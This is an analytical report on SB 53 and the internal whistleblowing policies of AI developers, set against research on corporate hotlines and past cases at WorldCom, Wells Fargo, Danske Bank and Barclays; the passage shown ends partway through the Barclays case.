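| Accept reports of catastrophic danger | Only if it also involves misconduct | Yes, and of much smaller risks | Only if it also involves a breach of the RSP |
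| Accept reports of a breach of the Transparency Act | Yes | Yes, if it raises a safety risk | Only if it also involves a breach of the RSP |
| Update the reporter monthly | One update within 30 days, then the outcome | A message when the review ends | No promise |
| Share reports with officers and directors quarterly | The Audit Committee may hear of serious cases | Compliance may escalate the concern | A quarterly update to the board |
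| Permit withholding from an accused leader | A conflict check before assigning the case | No stated rule | The reporter chooses a senior recipient |

OpenAI's policy is better on scope because it lets almost anyone report almost anything, while Anthropic's is better on informing the board. Neither company promises the monthly update, the duty a whistleblower would notice first. Both already have software that can deliver these updates, so if the companies do send them, it is strange that they don't tell staff to expect them.

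### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

Much less is public about the other large developers. In January 2026, AIWI wrote that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Some of them may not have to run an SB 53 channel, because the requirement depends on how much computing power a developer has used. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that Californian and European safety rules govern. The guide treats the two sets of rules together, so its list is weaker evidence about SB 53 alone.

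In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 survey, Google pointed to its general code of conduct, which is public, and said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Staff at Google DeepMind can presumably read those policies, but outsiders cannot check how long Google takes to reply to a report or who would assess one about a model.

Google's system has been criticized in the past. According to AIWI, a comparison of whistleblowing arrangements at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands put Google among the bottom three, and Trillium Asset Management, a Google investor, has called for a review of the company's whistleblowing policies. The Dutch comparison looked at general corporate systems, so it is weak evidence about how Google would handle a warning from an AI evaluator.

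xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private. This is the most troubling gap on the list, since xAI very probably has to run a channel and has disclosed little about it. AIWI credits both xAI and Meta with only minimal disclosure, a category that includes such things as a general statement against retaliation or a hotline address.

AIWI's comparison leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Both are listed companies, so each must have an anonymous channel for accounting complaints, and SB 53's sponsors named Microsoft among the companies that already had an internal process. Neither fact shows that an employee who reported a safety concern would get monthly updates, or that her report would reach directors. An employee at any of these five companies can ask the compliance department whether she may use the anonymous channel for a safety concern, who opens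 the report, how often she will hear back, and whether directors will see what she wrote. She may prefer to ask before she has anything to report, because asking shortly before an anonymous report makes it easier to guess who sent it.

### How outside groups rate the policies

AIWI has examined OpenAI's policies in the most detail. It judged the 2024 version against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU Whistleblower Directive. Outside experts helped, including the academic who convened the group that wrote ISO 37002, the international standard on whistleblowing systems. AIWI identified seven priority problems, including the legal team's conflict of interest, the lack of any promise to reply to people who file reports, and confusion about which reports would lead to an independent investigation.

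AIWI calls OpenAI's 2026 policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. That count is a generous measure of progress because it includes partial fixes. AIWI does not claim credit for the changes, since OpenAI told it that a revision was already under way.

AIWI also checked the new policy against SB 53. It concluded that OpenAI meets the core requirements but does not commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notices of employees' rights, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It added that OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

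AIWI says the company must both give notice annually and display it at all times, but either is enough. It also suggests that OpenAI may be treating all its employees as covered employees because it opened the anonymous channel to everyone. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI has one hotline and saw no reason to exclude anyone. The policy does not use the term "covered employee", so it is not evidence that section 1107.1(a) protects any given employee.

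AIWI's remaining criticisms of OpenAI go beyond SB 53. OpenAI offers no appeal if a reporter disagrees with the outcome, and it does not commit to measuring whether the system works. Only its European appendix promises to obtain a reporter's consent before sharing their identity, so an evaluator in Dublin has a clearer assurance than a colleague in San Francisco. Anthropic, by contrast, committed to monitoring its policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI described it as the first frontier AI company to do so publicly.

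The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. The late-2025 edition of its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* included AI-specific criteria, under which companies could score points for protecting people who report breaches of safety frameworks, take concerns to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or report that the company has deceived outside evaluators or suppressed test results. Three of the eight companies scored 9, 7 and 9 for AI-specific provisions overall, and the other five scored zero.

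Those scores are hard to interpret. At the time, OpenAI was the only company AIWI tracked that had published a whistleblowing policy, so at least two of the high scores must rest partly on other material, such as survey answers or safety frameworks. A zero may mean only that a company had not published its policy. The scores also predate OpenAI's 2026 policy and Anthropic's publication, so they can't be used to judge either.

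The newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gives no company an A in any category. In governance and accountability, the category under which the institute has placed whistleblowing, it gives one B, one C, one C-, one D+, one D- and four Fs. Each grade combines four indicators, so a company with a good reporting channel could still get a low grade. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). AIWI prefers OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, which is compatible with this ranking because the index covers much more than whistleblowing.

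The index depends on public information and on what companies choose to disclose. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the 2026 survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit companies that release open models. That may be true of some categories, but a company with open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

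Axios also reports that, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This affects the reporting channels because employees can report breaches only of commitments their company still has. A developer could improve its hotline while removing from its safety framework most of what employees would have used the hotline to report.

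### The campaign to publish policies, and the missing numbers

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, supported by more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, that scrutiny improves them, and that people should be able to read a company's policy before they take a job there. Companies in other industries, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs.

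The Information, a technology news site, reports that one AI company, which it does not name, responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. A law that allows disclosures to outsiders might do that, but publishing the name of the person who opens a report, or the deadline for replying to it, seems unlikely to.

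OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic seems to have published its own under some pressure, since SB 53 was about to take effect and AIWI had been campaigning for five months, although AIWI suggested that Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. OpenAI revised its policy days after SB 53 came into force, and Anthropic did the same a few weeks later. Outsiders can't establish what prompted either revision, but the timing suggests that legal duties encourage companies to publish more than the law requires.

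The campaign treats a published policy as the minimum and also asks companies to publish evidence of how their systems perform. Its suggested measures include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and how many reporters later left the company. According to AIWI's comparison, none of the six companies it tracks publishes this information. AIWI says Anthropic informally shared some usage details in a review of the RSP with METR, but no developer appears to publish regular figures. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

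Publishing the total number of reports would carry little risk for the people who file them. If Anthropic announced that it had received nine safety reports in a year, substantiated four and closed them in an average of six weeks, a manager would learn nothing about who wrote them. The company is more likely to worry about how the figures look, since journalists could read a high number as proof of danger and a low one as proof that employees are afraid to report. Publishing several measures each year, as AIWI suggests, would help.

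Large developers already have to compile most of this material for the monthly updates and the quarterly file. A compliance officer could prepare an annual table of totals from those records in perhaps a day.

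## What studies of corporate hotlines have found

No AI developer publishes regular figures on its reporting channel, so the quantitative evidence comes from other industries. Organizations that sell or promote hotlines produced much of it, but a regulator and several university researchers produced some of the most useful figures.

### Report volume and later lawsuits

The largest academic study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Outsiders rarely see such data, but NAVEX, the biggest seller of hotline systems and the company that handles Anthropic's anonymous reports, gave the two professors limited access to its records. They could see the type of each report, whether the reporter had given a name, how long the company's review took and how it ended,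 but not what the reporter had written.

Personnel matters such as discrimination, harassment and breaches of staff policy made up 54.9% of the reports. Business integrity, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest, made up 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8%, and workplace safety 8.1%. Accounting, the subject Congress required these hotlines to cover, made up 0.7%.

Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both. This suggests that reports help managers fix problems before anyone sues. If companies with more reports simply had more problems, they should have faced more lawsuits.

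The two professors summarized an earlier draft, based on more than 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, roughly the gap between a company with average use and one with fairly heavy use, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements the following year. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. The published paper has a larger sample and adds government fines, so its estimates may differ.

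The draft also found no link between heavy use of a hotline and the number of reports employees made to regulators. This gives little support to the fear that internal channels keep problems from reaching the authorities, but it does not refute it, because external reports are rare and a modest effect would be hard to detect.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them its employees report. A company with 100 problems whose staff report 20% of them receives 20 reports, while a company with 50 problems whose staff report 60% receives 30. A company that receives more reports may therefore have fewer problems.

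Some executives seem to make this mistake. In an article on NAVEX's website about the Stubben and Welch research, compliance officers describe leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports. According to the article, a company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees about the hotline.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and does not sell hotlines, surveyed companies about the year to June 2025, and 134 responded (ASIC, 2025). Among those with 5,000 or more employees, the median company that trained its staff regularly on whistleblowing received 0.45 reports per 100 employees. The median was 0.19 where staff had training only when they joined, and 0.05 where they had none. The ninefold difference between regular training and none seems unlikely to come from differences in misconduct alone.

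Thirty of the 134 companies, including six with more than 2,500 employees, had received no reports. ASIC accepts that a company might have none because managers resolve problems early or little goes wrong. But it advises companies with no reports to ask whether their staff know about the channel and trust it.

These findings don't prove that heavier hotline use prevents lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with heavier use were older and more profitable, while those with weaker corporate governance or signs of managed earnings used their systems less. Honest, competent managers might both encourage employees to speak up and avoid the conduct that gets companies sued, without either causing the other. Stubben and Welch adjusted for several company characteristics, but nobody has a good measure of managers' honesty.

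Causation could also run the other way, because managers who expect lawsuits may discourage written reports that the other side could demand in court. A convincing test would promote the hotline at randomly chosen companies and compare their lawsuits with those at the other companies. Stubben and Welch could not do this with historical records. Their sample also contains only customers of NAVEX, which has an interest in the result, although the study was peer-reviewed.

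### Testing hotlines by using them

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School used corporate hotlines to find out how many were broken, which records from working hotlines cannot show. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he sent each of nearly 250 companies four inquiries about possible misconduct, covering manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

Soltes found that one company in five had at least one obstacle on its phone, web or email hotline. The 12 kinds of obstacle included links to the wrong page, bounced emails and disconnected phone lines, and some made reporting impossible. About 10% of companies did not respond in time.

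*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), an earlier version of the study, explains the method in more detail. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed US firms. In a pilot, the details that reached a company by phone depended heavily on who took the call, and one company's line cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. He therefore submitted all the inquiries by web form or email over two months. Two weeks after each one, he checked for a reply, ignoring automatic acknowledgements.

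More than 90% of companies responded in time, and he concluded that critics overstate how routinely companies ignore reports. Companies also replied about as readily to complaints of harassment and discrimination as to those about money. But 13% discouraged anonymity, for example by saying they would prefer the reporter to give a name. Companies with recent regulatory violations were more likely to discourage it, as were those that a statistical model predicted to have weak internal controls.

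The study's main weakness is that it ends with the first reply. Harvard's lawyers worried about misleading companies, so Soltes framed each message as a question about something that might happen, and he did not answer when companies asked for more information, as most did. He therefore could not test whether anyone would have investigated properly, and he warns that a company can have a working hotline and still fail to investigate reports. He gives the example of the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year while, according to one of its audit managers, nobody adequately investigated them.

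The results may also make companies in general look better than they are, because large firms are more likely to have staff who look after a hotline. Company disclosures suggest the problem is wider. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that since 2008 have disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness in their controls.

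Soltes suggests that prosecutors should have the FBI test a company's hotline before they give the company credit for it. SB 53 gives nobody the job of testing reporting channels, so an evaluator who finds a dead link on her company's reporting page may be the first person to discover the problem.

### What the benchmark figures measure

Hotline vendors publish yearly averages that companies use to judge their own systems. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. Its figures look very different from ASIC's:

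| | NAVEX, 2025 | ASIC, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees (median) | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Organizations with no reports | Left out | 22% |
| Anonymous reports | 55% at the median organization | Over half, on average |
| Substantiated reports | 44% at the median organization | 24%, on average |
| Time to close a case | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |
| Source's interest | Sells hotlines | Regulates companies |

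Much of the gap in report volume comes from how each body counts. NAVEX leaves out organizations with fewer than 10 reports in the year, while ASIC includes the 30 companies with none. NAVEX also includes organizations that log complaints made in person to managers, which raises its median. Among those that log only web and phone reports, the median falls to 1.06. Even so, Australian companies seem to receive fewer reports, perhaps because Australian law defines whistleblowing narrowly. Companies told ASIC that only 39% of the reports they received qualified for legal protection.

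The figures for anonymity are closer, with Safecall, another hotline vendor, putting the anonymous share at 56% and NAVEX at 55%. But NAVEX's figure is the median across organizations, so a small charity counts as much as a hospital chain with thousands of reports. NAVEX also publishes the anonymous share for each type of report, and weighting these by the number of reports of each type gives an overall share of about 28%. So most people who report to NAVEX's customers seem to give their names, although at a typical customer most do not.

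At the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever logged back in, the highest share in five years. A company can therefore send every monthly update SB 53 requires to an employee who never reads them. It would help to show the date of the first update on the page where the employee receives her report key.

### What a substantiation rate means

NAVEX calls a report substantiated if the company's investigation finds it correct or partly correct. It calculates the substantiation rate by dividing these reports by all the reports the company reached a conclusion on, leaving out those with too little information to judge. If a company receives 100 reports, confirms 30, rejects 40 and cannot decide 30, its rate is 43% rather than 30%.

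The company also decides which reports are substantiated, so a low rate might mean that employees make careless accusations or that investigators do not look very hard. In ASIC's figures, the four companies whose investigations took under three weeks on average substantiated 15% of reports, while slower companies substantiated between 26% and 33%. Four companies are too few to prove a link, but a hurried investigation would plausibly find less. A high rate can also be a bad sign, because employees who expect not to be believed may report only what they can prove.

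The median organization in NAVEX's data substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may make weaker allegations, or investigators may fail to confirm valid ones because they cannot ask follow-up questions, which is plausible because few reporters log back in. Some investigators may also doubt anonymous reports from the start, as auditors in experiments found them less credible.

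Only 16% of retaliation complaints were substantiated. An employee who thinks her manager punished her for reporting must usually show his motive, which is harder than showing that money is missing. The company also has a strong reason not to find against itself, because a substantiated complaint could help her win a lawsuit. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that most of these complaints were false.

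### Who uncovers fraud

Employees' reports seem to be an important way of detecting fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which trains and certifies investigators and recommends hotlines, draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Accounting Today reports that organizations detected 43% of these frauds through a tip, almost three times the share detected through internal audits, the next most common method. CFO Brew reports that 55% of the tips came from employees. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that employees' tips exposed about 24% of the frauds.

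A tip can be an ordinary email or a customer's phone call, so these figures do not measure hotlines alone. The cases come from ACFE members' own investigations and therefore exclude undetected fraud.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) compared organizations with and without a hotline. The median fraud cost $100,000 and lasted 12 months where there was a hotline, against $200,000 and 18 months where there was none. As with the link between report volume and lawsuits, the hotline may not be the cause. An organization that pays for a hotline probably also spends more on auditors and training, and any of these could explain the difference.

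Academic research has found a smaller lead for employees. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds exposed at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Soltes's summary of their work, employees detected misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media did, but they exposed fewer than one in five of the frauds. A wide mix of other people exposed the rest.

### Whether whistleblowers report internally first

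Most whistleblowers probably tell their employer first, but estimates vary with the group studied. Soltes cites an SEC figure that 83% of people who used its whistleblower program had already raised the concern inside their company. The SEC's 2018 report gives that figure only for current and former employees who had won awards. The figure also includes people who had told nobody but understood that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew.

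The share was lower in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, a study meant to guide AI policy. Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. Fifteen people first reported inside their organization and fifteen outside it. At least 83% eventually reported outside.

The focus on famous cases probably explains part of the difference. An employee whose manager fixes the problem she reports never appears on a list of notable whistleblowers. The 30 cases also include six from intelligence agencies, and some of the best-known leakers went straight to journalists. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favors famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded.

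They recommend that a public whistleblower office pay rewards, accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have a case, and employ enough staff to handle the reports it receives. This advice applies better to the California Attorney General's hotline than to a company's channel. At least 40% of the whistleblowers worried that no one would act on their report, almost as many as the 43% who feared retaliation. That finding does apply to internal channels, and it adds to the case for SB 53's monthly update.

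### The claim that 90% of retaliation cases involve internal reporters

Advocates often warn employees against internal channels by citing retaliation cases. AIWI writes that internal whistleblowers account for "over 90% of corporate retaliation cases" under federal law, crediting research by Kohn and colleagues, and infers that reporting internally may raise an employee's risk. AIWI also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports.

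The 90% figure may well be right, but it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If about 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, the figure would be the same even if internal and external reporting were equally risky. To compare the risks, a researcher would need to know that share.

The calculation below assumes that exactly 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally and that the other 10% involve people who reported only to outsiders. It then varies the share of all whistleblowers who reported internally.

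| Whistleblowers who reported internally | Internal reporters' risk, compared with people who reported only outside |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 times as high |
| 83% | 1.8 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half |
| 99% | About one-eleventh |

The 90% figure could therefore mean that internal reporting is nine times as dangerous as external reporting, or far safer. Beri and Baker's 50% and the SEC's 83% come entirely or mostly from people who eventually reported outside their company, so they leave out many employees who told only their company. The true share of reporters who tell their company is probably higher. NAVEX's customers alone received about 54,000 reports on accounting and auditing in 2025, while the SEC received about 25,000 tips on all subjects in its 2024 fiscal year. These numbers cover different countries and subjects, but they suggest that internal reports are much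 more common.

Counting every internal report would make the comparison misleading in the other direction, because someone who complains about a colleague's time sheet is much less likely to provoke a powerful executive than someone who alleges fraud. A fair test would compare people with equally serious concerns, and the 90% figure is not based on such a comparison.

It also counts legal cases, which are a small and unusual part of all retaliation because a person must know that she has a claim, find a lawyer and be willing to sue. The share of internal reporters in these cases depends partly on which laws a researcher includes. Many retaliation laws cover internal reports, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that employees who have not reported to the SEC cannot use the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation.

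There is still a good argument that reporting internally under one's own name is risky. An employer can hardly punish an employee for a report it does not know about, and an anonymous tip to a regulator may never reach the employer. The risk of an anonymous internal report is somewhere in between, because the company may still guess who wrote it. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is sensible whatever the true figures are.

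Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary widely. Only 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data alleged retaliation, and ASIC found that about 3% of qualifying reports raised concerns about the mistreatment of a whistleblower. These figures may be too low, because people punished for using a hotline may not want to use it again. Of the 30 famous cases Beri and Baker studied, between 57% and 67% involved retaliation.

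Surveys of employees give higher figures still. In a 2020 survey of US employees by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an association of corporate ethics professionals, 79% of those who had reported misconduct believed they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in its 2017 survey. Hotline records almost certainly understate the problem, but the survey may well overstate it, since respondents decided for themselves what counted as retaliation and employers probably did not change that much in three years.

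### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Most of the reports in these studies are complaints about colleagues. The closest category in NAVEX's data to an AI safety warning is probably product quality and safety, which made up 0.69% of reports in 2025. Companies substantiated 69% of those reports, and only 18% were anonymous. AI safety warnings may be harder to substantiate, because an employee who finds a faulty brake can usually show it to somebody, while a biosecurity evaluator may have to persuade colleagues that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen in the future.

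The people in Beri and Baker's sample also knew more than an employee at an AI developer might. At least 90% of them understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. It was still going on in 80% of cases, and it typically lasted about three years in all. Someone who watches a fraud continue can gather evidence for months, but an employee who sees one strange test result a week before a release has to decide quickly and may be wrong.

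Report volume will be nearly useless for judging a channel this small. If a developer has 300 covered employees who report at NAVEX's median rate of 1.65 per 100, it would receive about five reports a year on all subjects. If only 0.69% of these concerned product safety, it would receive one such report about every 29 years. AI safety staff would surely report more often, since looking for danger is part of their job. Even at fifty times that rate, the company would expect fewer than two safety reports a year, and a year without any could easily be due to chance.

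Substantiation rates can also leave out disagreements about how dangerous a model is. If an evaluator reports that the company skipped a pathogen test, investigators can check the records. If she reports a 10% chance of the model contributing to a mass poisoning, and a colleague puts the chance at 0.1%, no document will settle the matter. Investigators might mark the report "insufficient information", and NAVEX's method would then exclude it from the rate. A developer could announce that it had substantiated 80% of its safety reports while leaving every serious disagreement about danger unresolved. Companies that publish figures should therefore list breaches of the safety framework separately from disputed forecasts, and state for each forecast whether they changed anything as a result.

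The link between hotlines and lawsuits is also hard to apply to AI developers. Ordinary companies face enough claims for researchers to detect a difference of a few percent, but a catastrophe may never happen at any developer, with or without a good channel. Personnel complaints are weak evidence of how an evaluator will behave when her report could delay a major release.

Soltes's method transfers best to AI developers, because a broken link blocks reports on any subject. A developer's internal auditors could send test messages through the channel several times a year and record whether anyone answered, how long it took and whether the monthly update arrived. One test could report a disputed forecast, to see whether it reached somebody able to judge it. Advance board approval would avoid most of the legal concerns that limited Soltes, who had to test the hotlines from outside without the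 companies' knowledge.

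## Cases in which internal reports were acted on, stalled or punished

Official investigations of past scandals show what happened to individual serious warnings after companies received them, which averages from hotline records do not. Investigators could read the emails and question people who had stayed silent. The older cases below come from telecommunications, banking and aircraft manufacturing. SB 53 applied to none of them, but each is a useful test of what the law's duties could achieve.

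### The auditors at WorldCom

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries in its accounts between 1999 and 2002. These included recording $3.85 billion of routine network costs as investments, which made the company look far more profitable than it was. The board later appointed three new directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that many people in finance and accounting had known about the fraud or suspected it. Some complained to their supervisors and a handful refused to make entries, but nobody took effective action until spring 2002.

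These employees feared for their jobs and often told the investigators that they had seen no independent person to complain to. Company policy sent them to their manager, human resources or the legal department. The investigators learned of only two complaints to human resources about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither, and both employees left soon afterwards. Before April 2002, nobody seems to have taken an accounting concern to the internal auditors. Some staff avoided the auditors because they believed the audit department reported to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was directing the fraud.

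WorldCom's internal auditors found the fraud through their own work. In May 2002 their head, Cynthia Cooper, started a planned review of capital spending early. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, gained access to the computerized ledger and quickly found very large, round-number entries. According to the company's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act*, Sullivan asked Cooper on 11 June to postpone the review until the third quarter. About a day later she contacted Max Bobbitt, the independent director who chaired the audit committee.

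On 13 June, Bobbitt and Farrell Malone, a partner at the company's new outside auditor, KPMG, decided it was too early to raise the matter with the full committee at the next day's meeting, because Cooper was still collecting evidence. On 17 June the controller, David Myers, told Cooper he had no documents to support the entries. On 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt for the rest of the week to find a justification. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that afternoon. On 25 June, 13 days after Cooper's first call, WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the false accounts.

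The delay Sullivan wanted would probably have helped him hide the fraud, because he planned to write off the false investments in a restructuring that quarter. If Cooper's findings had reached directors only through a quarterly report, he might have had time to complete the write-off. SB 53 allows quarterly reporting to directors and does not give employees a way to report directly to an independent director.

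An anonymous channel would have been more useful to the accountants, because fear was a large part of why they kept quiet. If the two people who went to human resources had used one, SB 53 would have required the company to share their complaints with its directors at the next quarterly update. But Sullivan was a director, so he would have been entitled to copies unless the complaints accused him.

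### Wells Fargo's ethics line

Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, and some employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not authorized. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, shows that the bank's investigators had identified the cause of the violations long before then.

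In August 2004 a manager in Wells Fargo's internal investigations group wrote that staff felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating, and that they cheated because they feared losing their jobs. The manager described two rival banks that had sharply reduced dismissals for cheating by changing their incentives, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing sales goals. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and human resources staff, among others. Four months later a task force sent a memorandum on its work to Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the whole retail bank, but it did not include the report's findings. Wells Fargo did not announce the end of its sales goals until September 2016.

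The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, examined its own supervision after the scandal. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that, since 2005, directors had regularly received reports in which sales violations were the largest category of ethics line cases. But the directors' own investigation emphasized that management did not identify sales practices to them as a "noteworthy risk" until 2014. Both accounts can be true if the board received the figures without an explanation of their significance.

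Managers also withheld figures from the board. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the retail bank. The presentation it received mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the total, which was 1,327 for 2014 alone.

In January 2010, OCC examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the incentive plans. She replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The examiners accepted this explanation, and the OCC found no evidence that they had looked for the cause. Research on hotlines supports the idea that heavy reporting can be a sign of trust, but trust does not explain why so many complaints were about the same kind of cheating.

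Some managers who reported fraud lost their jobs. A Wells Fargo manager in the Los Angeles area reported two bankers he supervised to his superiors and the ethics line. The bank gave him 90 days to find another position there and dismissed him when he could not. OSHA (2017) ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate him and pay about $5.4 million, including back pay and legal fees. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower* describes a similar order, for $577,500, in favor of a Pomona branch manager whom the bank dismissed in September 2011. She had called the ethics line three weeks earlier to report fake accounts, according to American Banker's *Feds may order Wells Fargo to rehire a second whistleblower*.

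In both cases OSHA concluded that reporting had at least contributed to the dismissal. The orders were preliminary, and Wells Fargo could appeal them. The bank told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that it disagreed with the Pomona findings and would ask for a full hearing.

The directors' law firm had not found a pattern of retaliation by April 2017, but its review was narrow and unfinished. The firm started with a list of 115 potential whistleblower cases and examined ten files from 2011 to 2013, so it did not cover the Los Angeles manager, whom the bank had dismissed in 2010. It asked 11 former employees for interviews, and 3 agreed. The bank's employment lawyers reviewed a larger group of 885 employees who had either given their names to the ethics line and then faced discipline within a year, or claimed retaliation in the press. This method would miss most anonymous callers whose managers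 had worked out who they were.

Under a law like SB 53, the board would have received the complaints as well as the totals, and could have read what branch staff said about their targets. But a director reading one complaint about a fake account would probably have concluded that one banker was dishonest. The board most needed the 2004 analysis, which SB 53 would not have required the company to share because its author did not submit it through a whistleblower channel. An AI safety researcher who writes an internal memo about a pattern of skipped tests should therefore consider filing it through the channel too. If she is a covered employee and the memo describes breaches of the framework, the company must then give it to its directors.

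The executives responsible for controls faced personal consequences much later. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) announced decisions against three former executives, including chief auditor David Julian and Claudia Russ Anderson, whom it faulted for failing to credibly challenge the retail bank's incentive program. That April, Julian and another audit executive ended their appeal by settling with the OCC (2025), which fined Julian $100,000 and the other executive $50,000. Anderson settled without admitting the OCC's allegations.

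### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Howard Wilkinson ran the Baltic trading business of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, from Tallinn. In late 2013 he began warning head office about suspicious foreign customers at the Estonian branch. He says he sent four reports to directors in Copenhagen (City A.M., *Danske Bank's British money laundering whistleblower reveals himself*). *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia* (2018), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, draws on a leaked document in which the whistleblower told the bank's executive board that it might have committed a criminal offense. He wrote that one customer's owners included members of Vladimir Putin's family and Russia's security service, the FSB.

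Wilkinson left in April 2014, four months after his first report, according to an email from him quoted in OCCRP's *Danske Bank Whistleblower Found to Be Bank's Employee*. Internal auditors and the Estonian regulator both found serious problems at the branch that year, but Danske did not fully part with its riskiest foreign customers until April 2016, according to ACAMS's *Danske Bank Alleges Former Staff Knowingly Assisted Money Launderers*. The article counts that as three years after the first alarm, but by Wilkinson's dates it was about two years and four months. In September 2018 an inquiry by the law firm Bruun & Hjejle reported that about €200 billion had passed through the branch over eight years, much of it suspicious, and the chief executive resigned.

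SB 53's quarterly duty might have helped at Danske, because it requires a company to share a report with both its senior managers and its directors. In a Danish bank, the senior managers make up an executive board that is separate from the board of directors. But informing the directors might not have been enough. Years earlier, according to ACAMS, Denmark's regulator had passed Danske's board of directors information from Russia's central bank about criminal money moving through Estonia, and the board did not act on it.

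Danske's main failure was acting slowly after its own auditors had confirmed problems. SB 53 sets no deadline for acting on a substantiated report. Wilkinson would at least have learned from the monthly updates SB 53 requires that the bank still had the customers. The bank arguably would have had to keep updating him after he left, since it would have owed the updates to the person who made the disclosure.

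Wilkinson's location would have been a problem too. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the whistleblower rules in California's Labor Code cover only employees whose contracts fall under California law. A safety researcher in a developer's London office whose contract is under English law is in roughly the same position. She may be able to use the company's channel but probably has no right to under SB 53.

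### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

In June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter about a senior banker the bank had recently hired. The sender, who claimed to be a shareholder, also criticized chief executive Jes Staley's role in the hiring. Staley thought the letter was an unfair attack on a colleague and wanted to know who had sent it. Colleagues advised him against looking for the sender, and he stopped. In July he asked the bank's security team to try again, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. The team got help from a US law enforcement agency but did not find the sender.

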